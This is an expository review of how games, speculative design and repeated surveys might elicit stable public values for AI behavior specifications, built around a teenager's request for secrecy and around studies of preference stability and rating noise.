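# Can Serious Games and Speculative Design Elicit Stable Public Values for AI Behavior Specifications?

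## Behavior specifications, elicitation methods and the meaning of "stable"

A behavior specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes one it calls a constitution. Employees wrote most of both documents, but the choices in them affect many other people. Some developers have started to ask the public what such documents should contain, mostly through surveys and rankings.

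Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value or prefer. Some researchers prefer to elicit values through games or exercises built on imagined futures, hoping that people who have played through a choice will give answers they have thought about and will stand by. It is an open question whether these methods produce such answers, and whether a developer could write the answers into a specification. Much of the evidence comes from health, the environment and transport, where researchers have used these methods for longer.

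A fifteen-year-old might tell an assistant that she has been skipping meals for weeks and ask it not to tell her parents. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that safety, freedom and privacy conflict in cases like hers. He argued that conversations with an AI deserve the kind of protection given to conversations with a doctor or a lawyer, but said that OpenAI would put safety first for users under 18. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm.

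Developers have since set different rules for when to alert parents. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) introduced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A reviewer checks each flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) restricts notifications to "limited high-risk situations", adds eating disorders to the list and limits what the parent learns. The technology writer Mike Elgan pointed out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that parents still cannot read the conversations. The girl who skips meals might therefore trigger a notification from OpenAI, but Meta's announcement does not mention eating disorders.

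A parent might never forgive a company that knew their child was at risk and didn't tell them. But teenagers who expect the company to tell their parents may stop talking, and some teenagers are in danger at home. Clinicians can help estimate how often alerting parents does good, but clinical findings can't settle how much privacy a fifteen-year-old should give up for a given gain in safety.

Part of this dispute lies outside the specification. An alert is a product feature, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product. The specification does have to settle whether the model agrees to keep the secret, warns her that it cannot promise secrecy, or urges her toward an adult she trusts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among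 the higher-risk areas for users aged 13 to 17. The update's principles put teen safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals. They also commit OpenAI to being transparent and to treating teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension, but they leave much of the reply's wording undecided.

### What a specification contains and what developers do with it

The most general part of a specification is a statement of values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganized the document around five: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand,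 choose and act for themselves. In the girl's case, care is a reason to bring in an adult, and agency is a reason to let her choose which adult and when.

Values this general do not determine a specific action, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also assigns levels of authority to instructions. In the October 27, 2025 version, no one can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Instructions from developers who build on the model come next, then those from users. The document also contains defaults, which apply when no one has asked for anything else. Users can change some defaults only by explicit instruction. Context can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a pirate also lifts the guideline against swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new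 texts and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged after the October 2026 revision.

Worked cases show how the principles apply, typically through a short prompt, a reply that follows the principles and one that does not. For the first version, in 2024, OpenAI used a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. The ideal reply lists them, and the other refuses. An invented entry for the girl's request might give the value as care for a young person's safety. The rule would forbid promising a minor secrecy about a danger to life, and the default would be to suggest a trusted adult, who need not be a parent. The worked case would be her message, followed by one acceptable and one unacceptable reply.

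Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors cultivating judgment and reserves absolute prohibitions for a small number of high-stakes matters. One of its examples is close to the teenager's case. It warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, may generalize from the rule and come to care more about covering itself than about the person. A public exercise that returned only a verdict ("refer her to a professional") would therefore be of little use to Anthropic, which also needs the reasons.

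Dozens of people at OpenAI have helped write the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final wording. OpenAI also showed an early draft of the under-18 principles to the American Psychological Association. Claude's constitution lists several Claude models as authors, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts. The public has played a smaller part. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

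These texts matter in practice because developers use them to train models. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that Claude itself uses the constitution to generate training data in the form of conversations to which the document is relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests them on scenarios meant to cover as many of its assertions as possible. Since August 2026, OpenAI's published tests have included cases involving users under 18 on self-harm and eating disorders. Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of the documents. A tester can mark a reply right or wrong only where the text is specific enough for a reply to violate it.

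Developers revise their behavior specifications often. OpenAI released its first version in May 2024, followed by a major update in February 2025 and another version dated April 11, 2025. Later revisions included an October 2025 version, under-18 principles in December 2025 and a reorganization in October 2026. OpenAI usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced a list of standalone principles, and the company expects the document to change in important ways.

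### Surveys, games and imagined futures

In a survey, researchers ask a sample of people fixed questions and record their answers. For the girl's case, they might describe her message and ask 1,000 adults whether the assistant should keep her secret, urge her to tell someone or alert her parents. Each respondent picks an answer, perhaps rates how sure they are, and goes on to the next question.

A serious game has rules, goals and consequences, and a purpose other than entertainment. Players could play the girl, her mother and the assistant over several simulated weeks, scoring points for the girl's health and for her willingness to keep talking. If the assistant reported everything, the girl would soon stop talking to it, and the players would have to decide whether to change its rule. But the designer chose that consequence. Another designer could penalize the assistant's silence instead,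 and the players might then learn the opposite lesson.

A gamified survey is a questionnaire with added game elements such as a story, characters or rewards. Respondents might follow the girl, as a cartoon character, through a school day and earn a badge for each question they answer about her secret, but their answers would not change what happens to her. Results from this format reflect the effects of the added elements and may not apply to games in which players' choices change what happens.

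Speculative design means making objects, scenes or stories from a possible future so that people can react to and discuss them. A workshop might mock up a family kitchen from 2035, with a wall panel showing what the household's AI assistant has reported and to whom. Parents and teenagers would walk through it and argue about who should be able to switch the panel off.

Design fiction is a form of speculative design that presents a future technology through a story or an invented artifact. A designer might write the alert that the girl's mother receives at work and the last message the girl sends before deleting her account. Readers would then discuss whether anything went wrong and, if so, where.

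Advocates of games often start with the weaknesses of questionnaires. In *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) note that autonomous agents acting for people need to know those people's ethical preferences, which are abstract and hard to elicit. They present their game as more dynamic and engaging than questionnaires or simple dilemmas. The game may well be more engaging, and an engaged player may spend longer on a hard question, but this isn't evidence that the player would give the same answer next week.

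### Four meanings of "stable"

In the plainest sense, a person's answer is stable if they give it again on another day. Response stability measures this as the share of repeated presentations of one question on which a person gives their own most common answer. If someone chooses between alert and silence in the girl's case ten times and picks the alert seven times, their response stability is 0.7. That is only slightly above chance, since a person who flipped a coin each time would average about 0.62 over ten presentations. Over two presentations the coin-flipper would average 0.75, so figures from studies with different numbers of repeats are not directly comparable.

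"Stable" can also mean that an answer stays the same when the question is reworded. "Should the assistant inform her parents?" and "Should the assistant break her confidence?" can describe the same act. If answers change when only the presentation changes, that is a framing effect. A respondent can answer each question consistently from day to day and still give contradictory answers to the two.

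A more demanding meaning of "stable" is that people give the same answer after they reflect or after their own position changes. A father who favors alerts might read how teenagers react to them, then learn that he will play the teenager in the next round. If he picks the same principle again, that is reflective endorsement. The October 2026 Model Spec draws a related distinction for individual users. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A developer that guesses what the public would think on reflection similarly substitutes its prediction for the public's decision.

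Finally, the distribution of answers in a population can stay the same while individuals change theirs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people favor an alert and 400 favor silence. A month later, 150 have switched in each direction. The split is still 60 to 40, although three in ten people have changed their minds.

A specification depends heavily on answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. OpenAI describes much of the work on the Model Spec as translation, turning existing material into simpler and more consistent text, so participants' own words will seldom appear in it unchanged. Users then describe the same situation to the model in many different ways. If support for alerts collapses when the wording changes from "inform" to "betray", the developer does not know which rule the public supported.

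Reflection matters most for rules that nobody can override, since these bind people who took no part in the exercise. A hasty public preference about a guideline does less damage because any user can set the guideline aside. Defaults have to suit a very large number of people, so the distribution of answers across the population matters more than whether each respondent's answer stays constant. In a large survey, individual switches partly cancel out, although purely random answers also pull every two-way result toward an even split. A workshop of twenty is too small to rely on such cancelling. If three people switch to the same side, the result moves by 15 percentage points. Answers should at least outlast the gap between the exercise and the revision that uses them, which for the Model Spec has often been a matter of months.

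A stable value is not necessarily a good one. Prejudices can be very stable, and so can mistakes. A mother who believes that alerts come with a full transcript may oppose them every time she is asked, then change her mind when she hears how little they disclose. Her change is a preference shift, meaning any change in what a person favors between two points in time, whatever its cause. A measure of stability alone would count it against the method that informed her, even though she has moved toward a considered judgment, a view held after learning the relevant facts, weighing the trade-offs and hearing objections. Easy questions, by contrast, inflate the measure. Nearly everyone will agree, whenever and however they are asked, that an assistant should not mock the girl, so a developer learns nothing new from their agreement.

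### Two tests for an elicitation method

One test of a game or workshop is whether it works better than a good survey. In a good survey, researchers pretest the wording, give respondents the same facts as the game's players and about as much time to think, ask for reasons, and question the same people again later. Almost any well-run workshop will seem to produce more thoughtful answers than a careless questionnaire, but the briefing or the extra time may explain the difference. The fairest comparison randomly assigns people to the game or the survey and then asks both groups the same follow-up questions. Games and workshops usually cost more per participant, so the survey is the better choice if the results are equally good.

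The output should also be something a specification could use. By OpenAI's own standard, a reader given a realistic prompt should be able to write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or violating the specification. The company notes that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new worked cases in the October 2026 version fail this standard because their answers are obvious and teach nothing about difficult cases. The same objection would apply to a workshop that reported that participants "value trust". A usable result would be that the assistant should tell the girl, before she confides anything more, that it cannot promise secrecy, and then help her choose an adult to talk to. It would also include what participants wanted the assistant to do if she answers that she is afraid of her father.

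## Whether games and imagined futures reveal values or create them

A mother answers a survey about the girl who skips meals and says the assistant should alert the parents. She then plays the game, in which the girl stops talking to an assistant that reports everything, and afterwards she says it should keep quiet. The game may have helped her see what she already cared about, or she may have formed a new opinion from the material the designer gave her. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about which of these usually happens, and a developer needs some view on it before deciding which of her two answers to use.

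### Discovered and constructed preferences

The economist Charles Plott took the more hopeful view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis is that people have values of their own but need practice and feedback on an unfamiliar question before their choices reflect them. If he is right, the mother's survey answer is a noisy first measurement of her values, and several rounds of a well-made game should give a better one. Researchers would also improve a survey by explaining the consequences and asking her again.

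In the edited volume *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) describe how people often have no ready answer and construct one from the cues around them, including misleading ones. The evidence began with gambling experiments, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino that Slovic (1995) recounts. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. People seem to look mainly at the odds when choosing a bet but start from the prize when pricing one.

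Plott was among the skeptics. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments meant to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the preference reversals persisted. He later conceded, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, which economists keep because no alternative accomplishes as much. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which supports the view that people discover their preferences.

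It is less persuasive on moral questions. Traders in those markets lost money when their prices contradicted their choices, but nothing comparable corrects a mistaken view of how much privacy a fifteen-year-old should have. In a game, the designer decides what feedback players get, so practice may only bring players closer to the designer's picture of teenagers.

Consistent answers also don't show that people held a value before they were asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Still, more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.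 In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise and were asked whether they would hear it again for either 10 or 50 cents, depending on their group. They then named their own price nine times. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the gap did not close with repetition. The researchers suggest that an arbitrary first answer becomes "imprinted" and people then keep later answers in line with it.

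If moral answers behave this way, a public exercise may get the order of values right but the levels wrong. Participants might reliably put the girl's life ahead of her privacy, while their view of how many skipped meals justify an alert depends on the first number mentioned. Developers need that threshold and rarely need help ranking the values.

On the construction account, survey respondents build their answers from the wording and order of the questions, and players build theirs from the score, the story and the other players, so neither method gives a neutral reading. The legal scholar Claire Hill draws the general lesson that the process of elicitation matters in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (2008). Slovic and two colleagues had earlier urged survey designers to think of themselves as architects building a defensible answer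 rather than archaeologists digging one up. That role would also suit game designers, provided they accept responsibility for the answers they help build.

### What could make an answer better

A questionnaire describes what follows an alert, whereas a player has to deal with it for a few rounds. She may notice a danger she would have missed on paper, such as a girl who no longer tells anyone how little she eats. If people discover their values through feedback, this should help. But experience doesn't always settle what people value. Everyone in the noise experiments had heard the noise before pricing it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that some people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense even of whether it was good or bad. The game's consequences are also simulated, so the player learns how she reacts to a silent daughter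 but not how often real daughters go silent.

Games can also force trade-offs. Survey respondents can ask for complete safety and complete privacy, but a player with one move per round has to give something up. How the designer sets up that choice still affects the result. Slovic describes a study of two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programs, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. People weigh the more important consideration more heavily when they choose than when they balance one quantity against another. So players with a single alert button will probably favor safety, and players who must give up units of the girl's trust for safety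 will probably give trust more weight. Either result is more useful to a developer than a wish for both safety and privacy, but developers should compare the two results before writing a rule.

Playing another person can lead a participant to considerations they had missed. A father who has to play the girl needs to find reasons for her to keep talking, all of which may be new to him. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) compares games to a library from which players borrow unfamiliar ways of acting. He suspects that lawyers and judges do something similar, and that a person who wants balanced beliefs might do well to argue one side wholeheartedly while someone else argues the other. But without teenagers at the table to correct his idea of a fifteen-year-old, the father may just act out a stereotype.

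Imagined futures give participants some distance from their own situation. A father whose daughter is fifteen has a stake in today's rule, but she will be an adult by 2035, so he can consider the kitchen panel from the earlier example without wondering what it would have told him last week. But people who stand to lose nothing may not think very hard, and since nobody knows what household assistants will be able to do in 2035, participants are judging the designer's guess along with the moral question.

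### What could make it worse

Nguyen reports that the board game designer Reiner Knizia considers the scoring system his most important tool because it creates the players' motivations. Suppose a game awards three points for each week of the girl's good health and one for each week of conversation. Most players will alert her parents early. If the designer swaps the weights, the same people will wait. The game researcher Miguel Sicart argues that games do ethical harm by putting numbers on good and evil, which he thinks cuts off moral reflection. Nguyen defends this clarity as one of the pleasures of play, a rest from the confusion of ordinary values. Yet he grants that the clarity would be "something of a lie" if the purpose of games were simply to represent life. A game built to find out how people weigh a girl's health against her privacy comes close to having that purpose.

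The first story in a workshop may influence later judgments, much as the first price people consider can influence what they ask for later. In one of the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, each student considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three figures, but students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average and those who had started at 10 asked for 45. The first figure had more influence than the most recent one. A workshop that opens with a girl's death and closes with a confidence that turned out well might therefore be less balanced than it looks. The effect may be smaller or absent with stories, but designers can test for it by reversing the order for half the groups.

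Genre also brings expectations. Nguyen mentions *Fiasco*, a role-playing game about bungled crimes whose rules reward players for acting against their own characters' interests, because disaster makes the story funnier. People who have watched films about sinister machines know that a household AI in a story is supposed to turn on its owners. A participant who has the kitchen panel betray the family may be expressing a fear or just telling a good story.

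Participants may also want to please the facilitator. Slovic argues that people look for reasons they can defend when they choose. In one study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers attributed this to the nobler reasons for preferring clean air. A noble answer is even more tempting in front of a facilitator who plainly cares about teenagers' rights. Agreement among participants doesn't remove the problem. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against each other for payment to listen to the noise, bids within each group converged toward the level suggested by its arbitrary starting figure.

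The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, saw a similar difficulty in medicine. A doctor who informs a patient and lays out the options helps construct the patient's preference. MacLean concluded that the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple guidelines. Facilitators are in much the same position, though they usually have less time.

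### Whose goal does a move express?

Nguyen's theory broadens the worry about scoring into a more general objection. He describes friends who open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They had no interest in green tokens before, but they care intensely about them during the game and then pack them away when it ends. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. Some players want victory itself or its rewards, but others take on the wish to win only because they enjoy the struggle, which he calls striving play. He argues that their wish is real while it lasts because it directs their choices and determines which moves count as mistakes. In his account, these players also remain aware, in the background, of their ordinary concerns, so they can check whether the game is still worth playing and stop if a fire alarm goes off.

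Suppose the mother withholds an alert in the third round because conversation earns points. On Nguyen's account, her move expresses a goal she sincerely holds, but the designer gave her that goal and she will drop it when the game ends. A developer that counts the move as a vote for confidentiality has learned mainly about the game's scoring rules.

The objection doesn't apply to every exercise. Nguyen treats make-believe as a different form of play, and a workshop without points or winners doesn't give participants a temporary wish to win. But in make-believe, people's choices can still differ from what they want within the story. In an example Nguyen borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton, children pretend that tree stumps are bears. Within the story they want to escape, but instead of leaving the forest they run toward more stumps because they want the thrill. Adults who enjoy a frightening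 imagined future may likewise steer toward it. Paying players doesn't solve the problem either. Money can give them a lasting reason to score well, but if the points misrepresent what matters to them, they have a financial incentive to misrepresent their own values.

The best reply is *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* (2023), by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. She agrees that players can want to win for a while, but denies that they usually shut out the rest of their lives. In her experience, even skilled and absorbed players stay aware of their real relationships with the other players and feel responsible for their moves. In Brenda Romero's board game *Train*, players work to move yellow pieces efficiently along the tracks and then realize that they have been shipping prisoners to concentration camps. The design depends on players feeling complicit, which would make no sense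 if their moves belonged only to a temporary self. Camp has a milder reaction of the same kind to Monopoly, which she dislikes because playing it shows her that she can be ruthless and even enjoy it.

Camp's argument shows that players bring their own values into a game, but a researcher still has to work out which moves reflect them. The best candidates are moves that lose points, because a player may make a move that earns points just for the score. If the mother alerts the parents knowing that this will lose her the game, the scoring cannot explain her choice.

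Designers can also collect choices that don't affect the score. They might pause the game and ask players which rule a real assistant should follow, or invite them to rewrite the scoring and defend the changes. Camp observes that children often put as much energy into haggling over the rules as into playing. This haggling could well be the most useful part of the session for someone drafting a behavior specification.

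In a debriefing after play, the facilitator asks players why they acted as they did and whether they would want the same outside the game. If Nguyen is right, players have by then dropped the goal they adopted for the game. But Camp argues that habits of attention can linger, so a kind person who plays Monopoly to placate a child may come away quicker to spot other people's financial weaknesses. Players can also come away expecting life to offer goals as clear as a game's. If players' values can influence how they play, the game's scoring can also influence what they say in the debriefing. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning different scoring rules to groups and comparing what the groups say afterwards.

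### When a change of mind is an improvement

Even a perfect debriefing would not settle whether the mother's second opinion is better than her first. One way to compare them comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who began from considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make these when they are able to judge well, are in a fit state to do so and want to get it right. They should be reasonably informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A survey respondent who knows nothing about eating disorders does not meet the first condition. A player who has just watched the girl collapse, with points at stake, may know more but still not meet the other two, which is a good reason to ask for her verdict later, when she has calmed down.

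Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, and the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* also excludes those that are not stable over time. Critics reply that a hesitant judgment may be worth considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull toward equality, and who would lose this better part of his outlook if he discarded everything he was unsure of. An elicitation exercise that kept only confident answers would make a similar mistake on new questions about AI, where hesitation is often reasonable.

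People start with considered judgments, compare them with general principles, and adjust whichever seems weaker until the two agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, people make their existing opinions consistent. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, they examine rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields, and may end up with very different views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* lists the range of activities people have undergone as one of the things that remove bias from their judgments, and a game could be one such activity.

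Rawls's follower Norman Daniels added the condition that a background theory should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments that already favor it. Game designers should take this condition seriously. Suppose a designer who believes in confidentiality writes a game in which every alert silences the girl, and the players come to favor confidentiality. Their agreement gives confidentiality no support beyond the designer's own opinion. It would give some if the designer had used clinical studies to set the rate at which simulated teenagers fall silent.

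Reflective equilibrium does not rule out objectionable preferences. Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1995) starts from the problem that simply counting satisfied wants treats a starving person's meal and a sadist's pleasure alike. Goodin thinks we should see whether "dirty" preferences can be cleaned before we turn to protecting individuals with rights, as many people do. In his view, we hesitate because we treat a preference as a bare ranking and ignore the reasons behind it. Two parents may both rank alerts first, one out of fear for a child's life and the other out of a wish to control the child. A survey that records only the ranking cannot distinguish them, but a game or survey that asks for reasons might.

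Laundering preferences is riskier when the developer does it. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) includes external preferences, roughly those about other people's lives, among the candidates for laundering. Most public input on AI behavior consists of external preferences, because participants are saying how a model should treat strangers. If a developer removed all of them, little input would remain, and if it removed only the ones it disliked, the result would reflect its own preferences. It is safer to let participants withdraw or revise their own preferences after hearing from the people who would be affected.

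These arguments suggest when a developer can treat a preference shift as an improvement. The participant should be able to say what changed her mind, and it should be relevant to the question, like a fact, an argument or another person's situation, rather than a point total. She should still hold the new view after a pause, and after learning how the designer built the exercise and on what assumptions. Ideally, similar people would reach the same view through a differently designed exercise. Some cases will still be hard to judge. For example, a vivid death in a story doesn't show the mother how often such deaths occur, but it may make her attend to a risk she had been avoiding. Researchers could give her the actual frequency and see whether she changes her mind again.

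### Predictions

Stable responses alone cannot show whether a game revealed players' values or created them, because players repeat an answer the game instilled as consistently as one it helped them discover. Experiments are more informative when they give everyone the same facts but vary something that should not matter, such as the opening scene or the scoring weights. Groups that start apart should converge with practice if players are discovering their values, but settle on different answers if they are constructing them. If they are constructing them, rankings should also change less than thresholds across these variations.

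Comparing games with surveys should also help distinguish the two accounts. On the discovery account, a survey with the same briefing and time to think should give nearly the same results as a game, and any advantage of the game should be largest on unfamiliar questions. On the construction account, the two formats could give different results even when participants receive the same information.

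Researchers who think people construct their preferences disagree about how long those preferences last. Imprinting implies that an answer formed in a game will guide later ones, although Ariely and colleagues followed their subjects only within single sessions, which typically lasted about 25 minutes. Simon and colleagues (2008) concluded that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in future decisions. If that holds for moral answers, opinions formed in a game should fade within weeks, probably before a developer finishes its next revision.

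Nguyen's theory implies that changing the score will change players' moves but hardly affect their unscored answers afterwards, while Camp's allows some carryover. Having players swap roles would provide another test, similar to experiments in which players choose an AI assistant's principle, see its effects and choose again. Parents who play the girl first and parents who play her second should end up with similar views if playing her informs them, but if it only anchors them, their final views should still depend on which role they played first.

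## Repeated surveys: how often people change their moral answers

To judge whether a game produces steadier answers than an ordinary survey, researchers need to know how steady survey answers are. Several groups have measured this by asking the same people the same questions more than once, over periods from a few minutes to two years. Most of the questions concern medicine, hypothetical accidents or the environment, but a few studies cover how people rate AI models' replies.

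### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and made 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize. In one pair, the kidney would give ten more years of life to an underweight patient who supports an elderly relative and has waited five years. The other patient would gain twenty years and could work twice as many hours, but is obese, has no dependents and has waited three years. Choices between these two patients split 53% to 47%.

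The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. On the pairs meant to be uncontroversial, these people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided them, they departed from it 10 to 14% of the time on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of around 10 to 18%. Some people always gave the same answer on a divisive pair, and others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Overall consistency in that study averaged about 93%, but half of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, so this average understates how often people changed their answers on the divisive ones.

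Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study, a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The closeness of the choice mattered more. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail about a patient, and people switched more often when the two patients' totals were close.

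This is a problem for anyone who wants to know where people draw a line, because close cases are the most informative. In the case of the girl who skips meals, nearly everyone might want the assistant to act once she has collapsed. A developer would learn more by asking about the second or third week of skipped meals, but people's answers would probably waver there. Boerstler and colleagues also warn that their participants had nothing at stake, and that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent. The same could be true of parents and teenagers.

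### A larger study and a flattering measure

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The six repeated pairs appeared twice per session, so everyone in the analysis saw each pair at least six times. Both teams scored a person's answers to a repeated question in the same way:

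response stability = (times the person gave their own most common answer) ÷ (times the person saw the question)

On average, participants gave something other than their most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and more often when the details were evenly balanced. People who stay for three sessions may be more conscientious than those who drop out, in which case the general public would change their answers more often.

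Response stability can make people look more consistent than they are, since someone who answered six presentations by flipping a coin would score about 0.66 on average. Of the 64 possible sequences of six flips, 20 split three to three, 30 split four to two, 12 split five to one, and 2 are unanimous, so the most common answer appears 3.94 times out of six on average. Random answers would therefore produce about 34% instability, and the 20% that Keswani and colleagues found on their least stable pair is more than half of that.

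The repeated pairs made up only a small part of each session. To use the other answers as well, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how they weighed years of life, dependents, past crimes and so on. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the share of predictions on which the two models agree, corrected for chance agreement. A score of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Scores fell as the gap between sessions grew, which suggests that the way people decided drifted over time, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

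Boerstler and colleagues had earlier compared people with themselves and with each other. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of predictions, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. This six-point gap probably understates how much people resemble themselves, because each single-session model was fitted to only 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated chooser who always followed fixed rules, agreement between sessions was only 88%.

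People with less stable answers are also harder to predict, which matters to a developer that trains a model on those answers. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both response stability and model stability. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the lower half on both measures than for the 147 in the upper half on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for every group. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse as more time passed after the session used for training.

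### What 15% noise does to a result

Suppose everyone has a settled view on whether the assistant should alert the girl's parents, but each answer has a random 15% chance of departing from that view. This is close to what Boerstler and colleagues found on their most divisive pairs. A person's answers in two sessions agree if both match their settled view (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225) or both depart from it (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). The answers therefore agree 74.5% of the time, so about a quarter of respondents will seem to have changed their minds although none has.

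Now suppose that 60% of people truly favor an alert and 40% favor silence. The survey counts 85% of the first group and 15% of the second as favoring an alert:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

Noise at this rate shrinks any majority's lead by 30%, so the true split of 60 to 40 appears as 57 to 43.

A larger sample does not correct this. It reduces sampling error, the chance variation in who takes part, but the new respondents depart from their settled views as often as the old ones. With 1,000 respondents, the survey's estimate is 57 plus or minus about 3 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, and the true figure of 60 would fall well outside it. Asking some of the same people twice is more useful. If 74.5% of them repeat their answer, the developer can calculate the error rate of 15% and then the true split.

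That correction assumes both sides slip equally often. If supporters of an alert slipped 25% of the time and supporters of silence only 5%, perhaps because the question used the word "betray", only 47% of answers would favor an alert, and the survey would show the wrong majority.

### Ratings of AI replies

Evidence on AI suggests that people's slips can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its replies. One collection contained 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

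One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In the kidney studies, easy questions produced steady answers, but a greeting gives people hardly anything to judge, so they may just pick a number. Unstable answers can mean either that a question is hard or that people have no opinion on it. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on which aspect the rater noticed. Because the raters gave no reasons, the researchers relied on their own reading of the content to sort such cases into missing opinions and opinions formed on the spot.

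In the other collection, people rated how harmful prompts were. Those who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a developer that dropped inconsistent raters as routine quality control could end up with a stricter standard that nobody had decided on.

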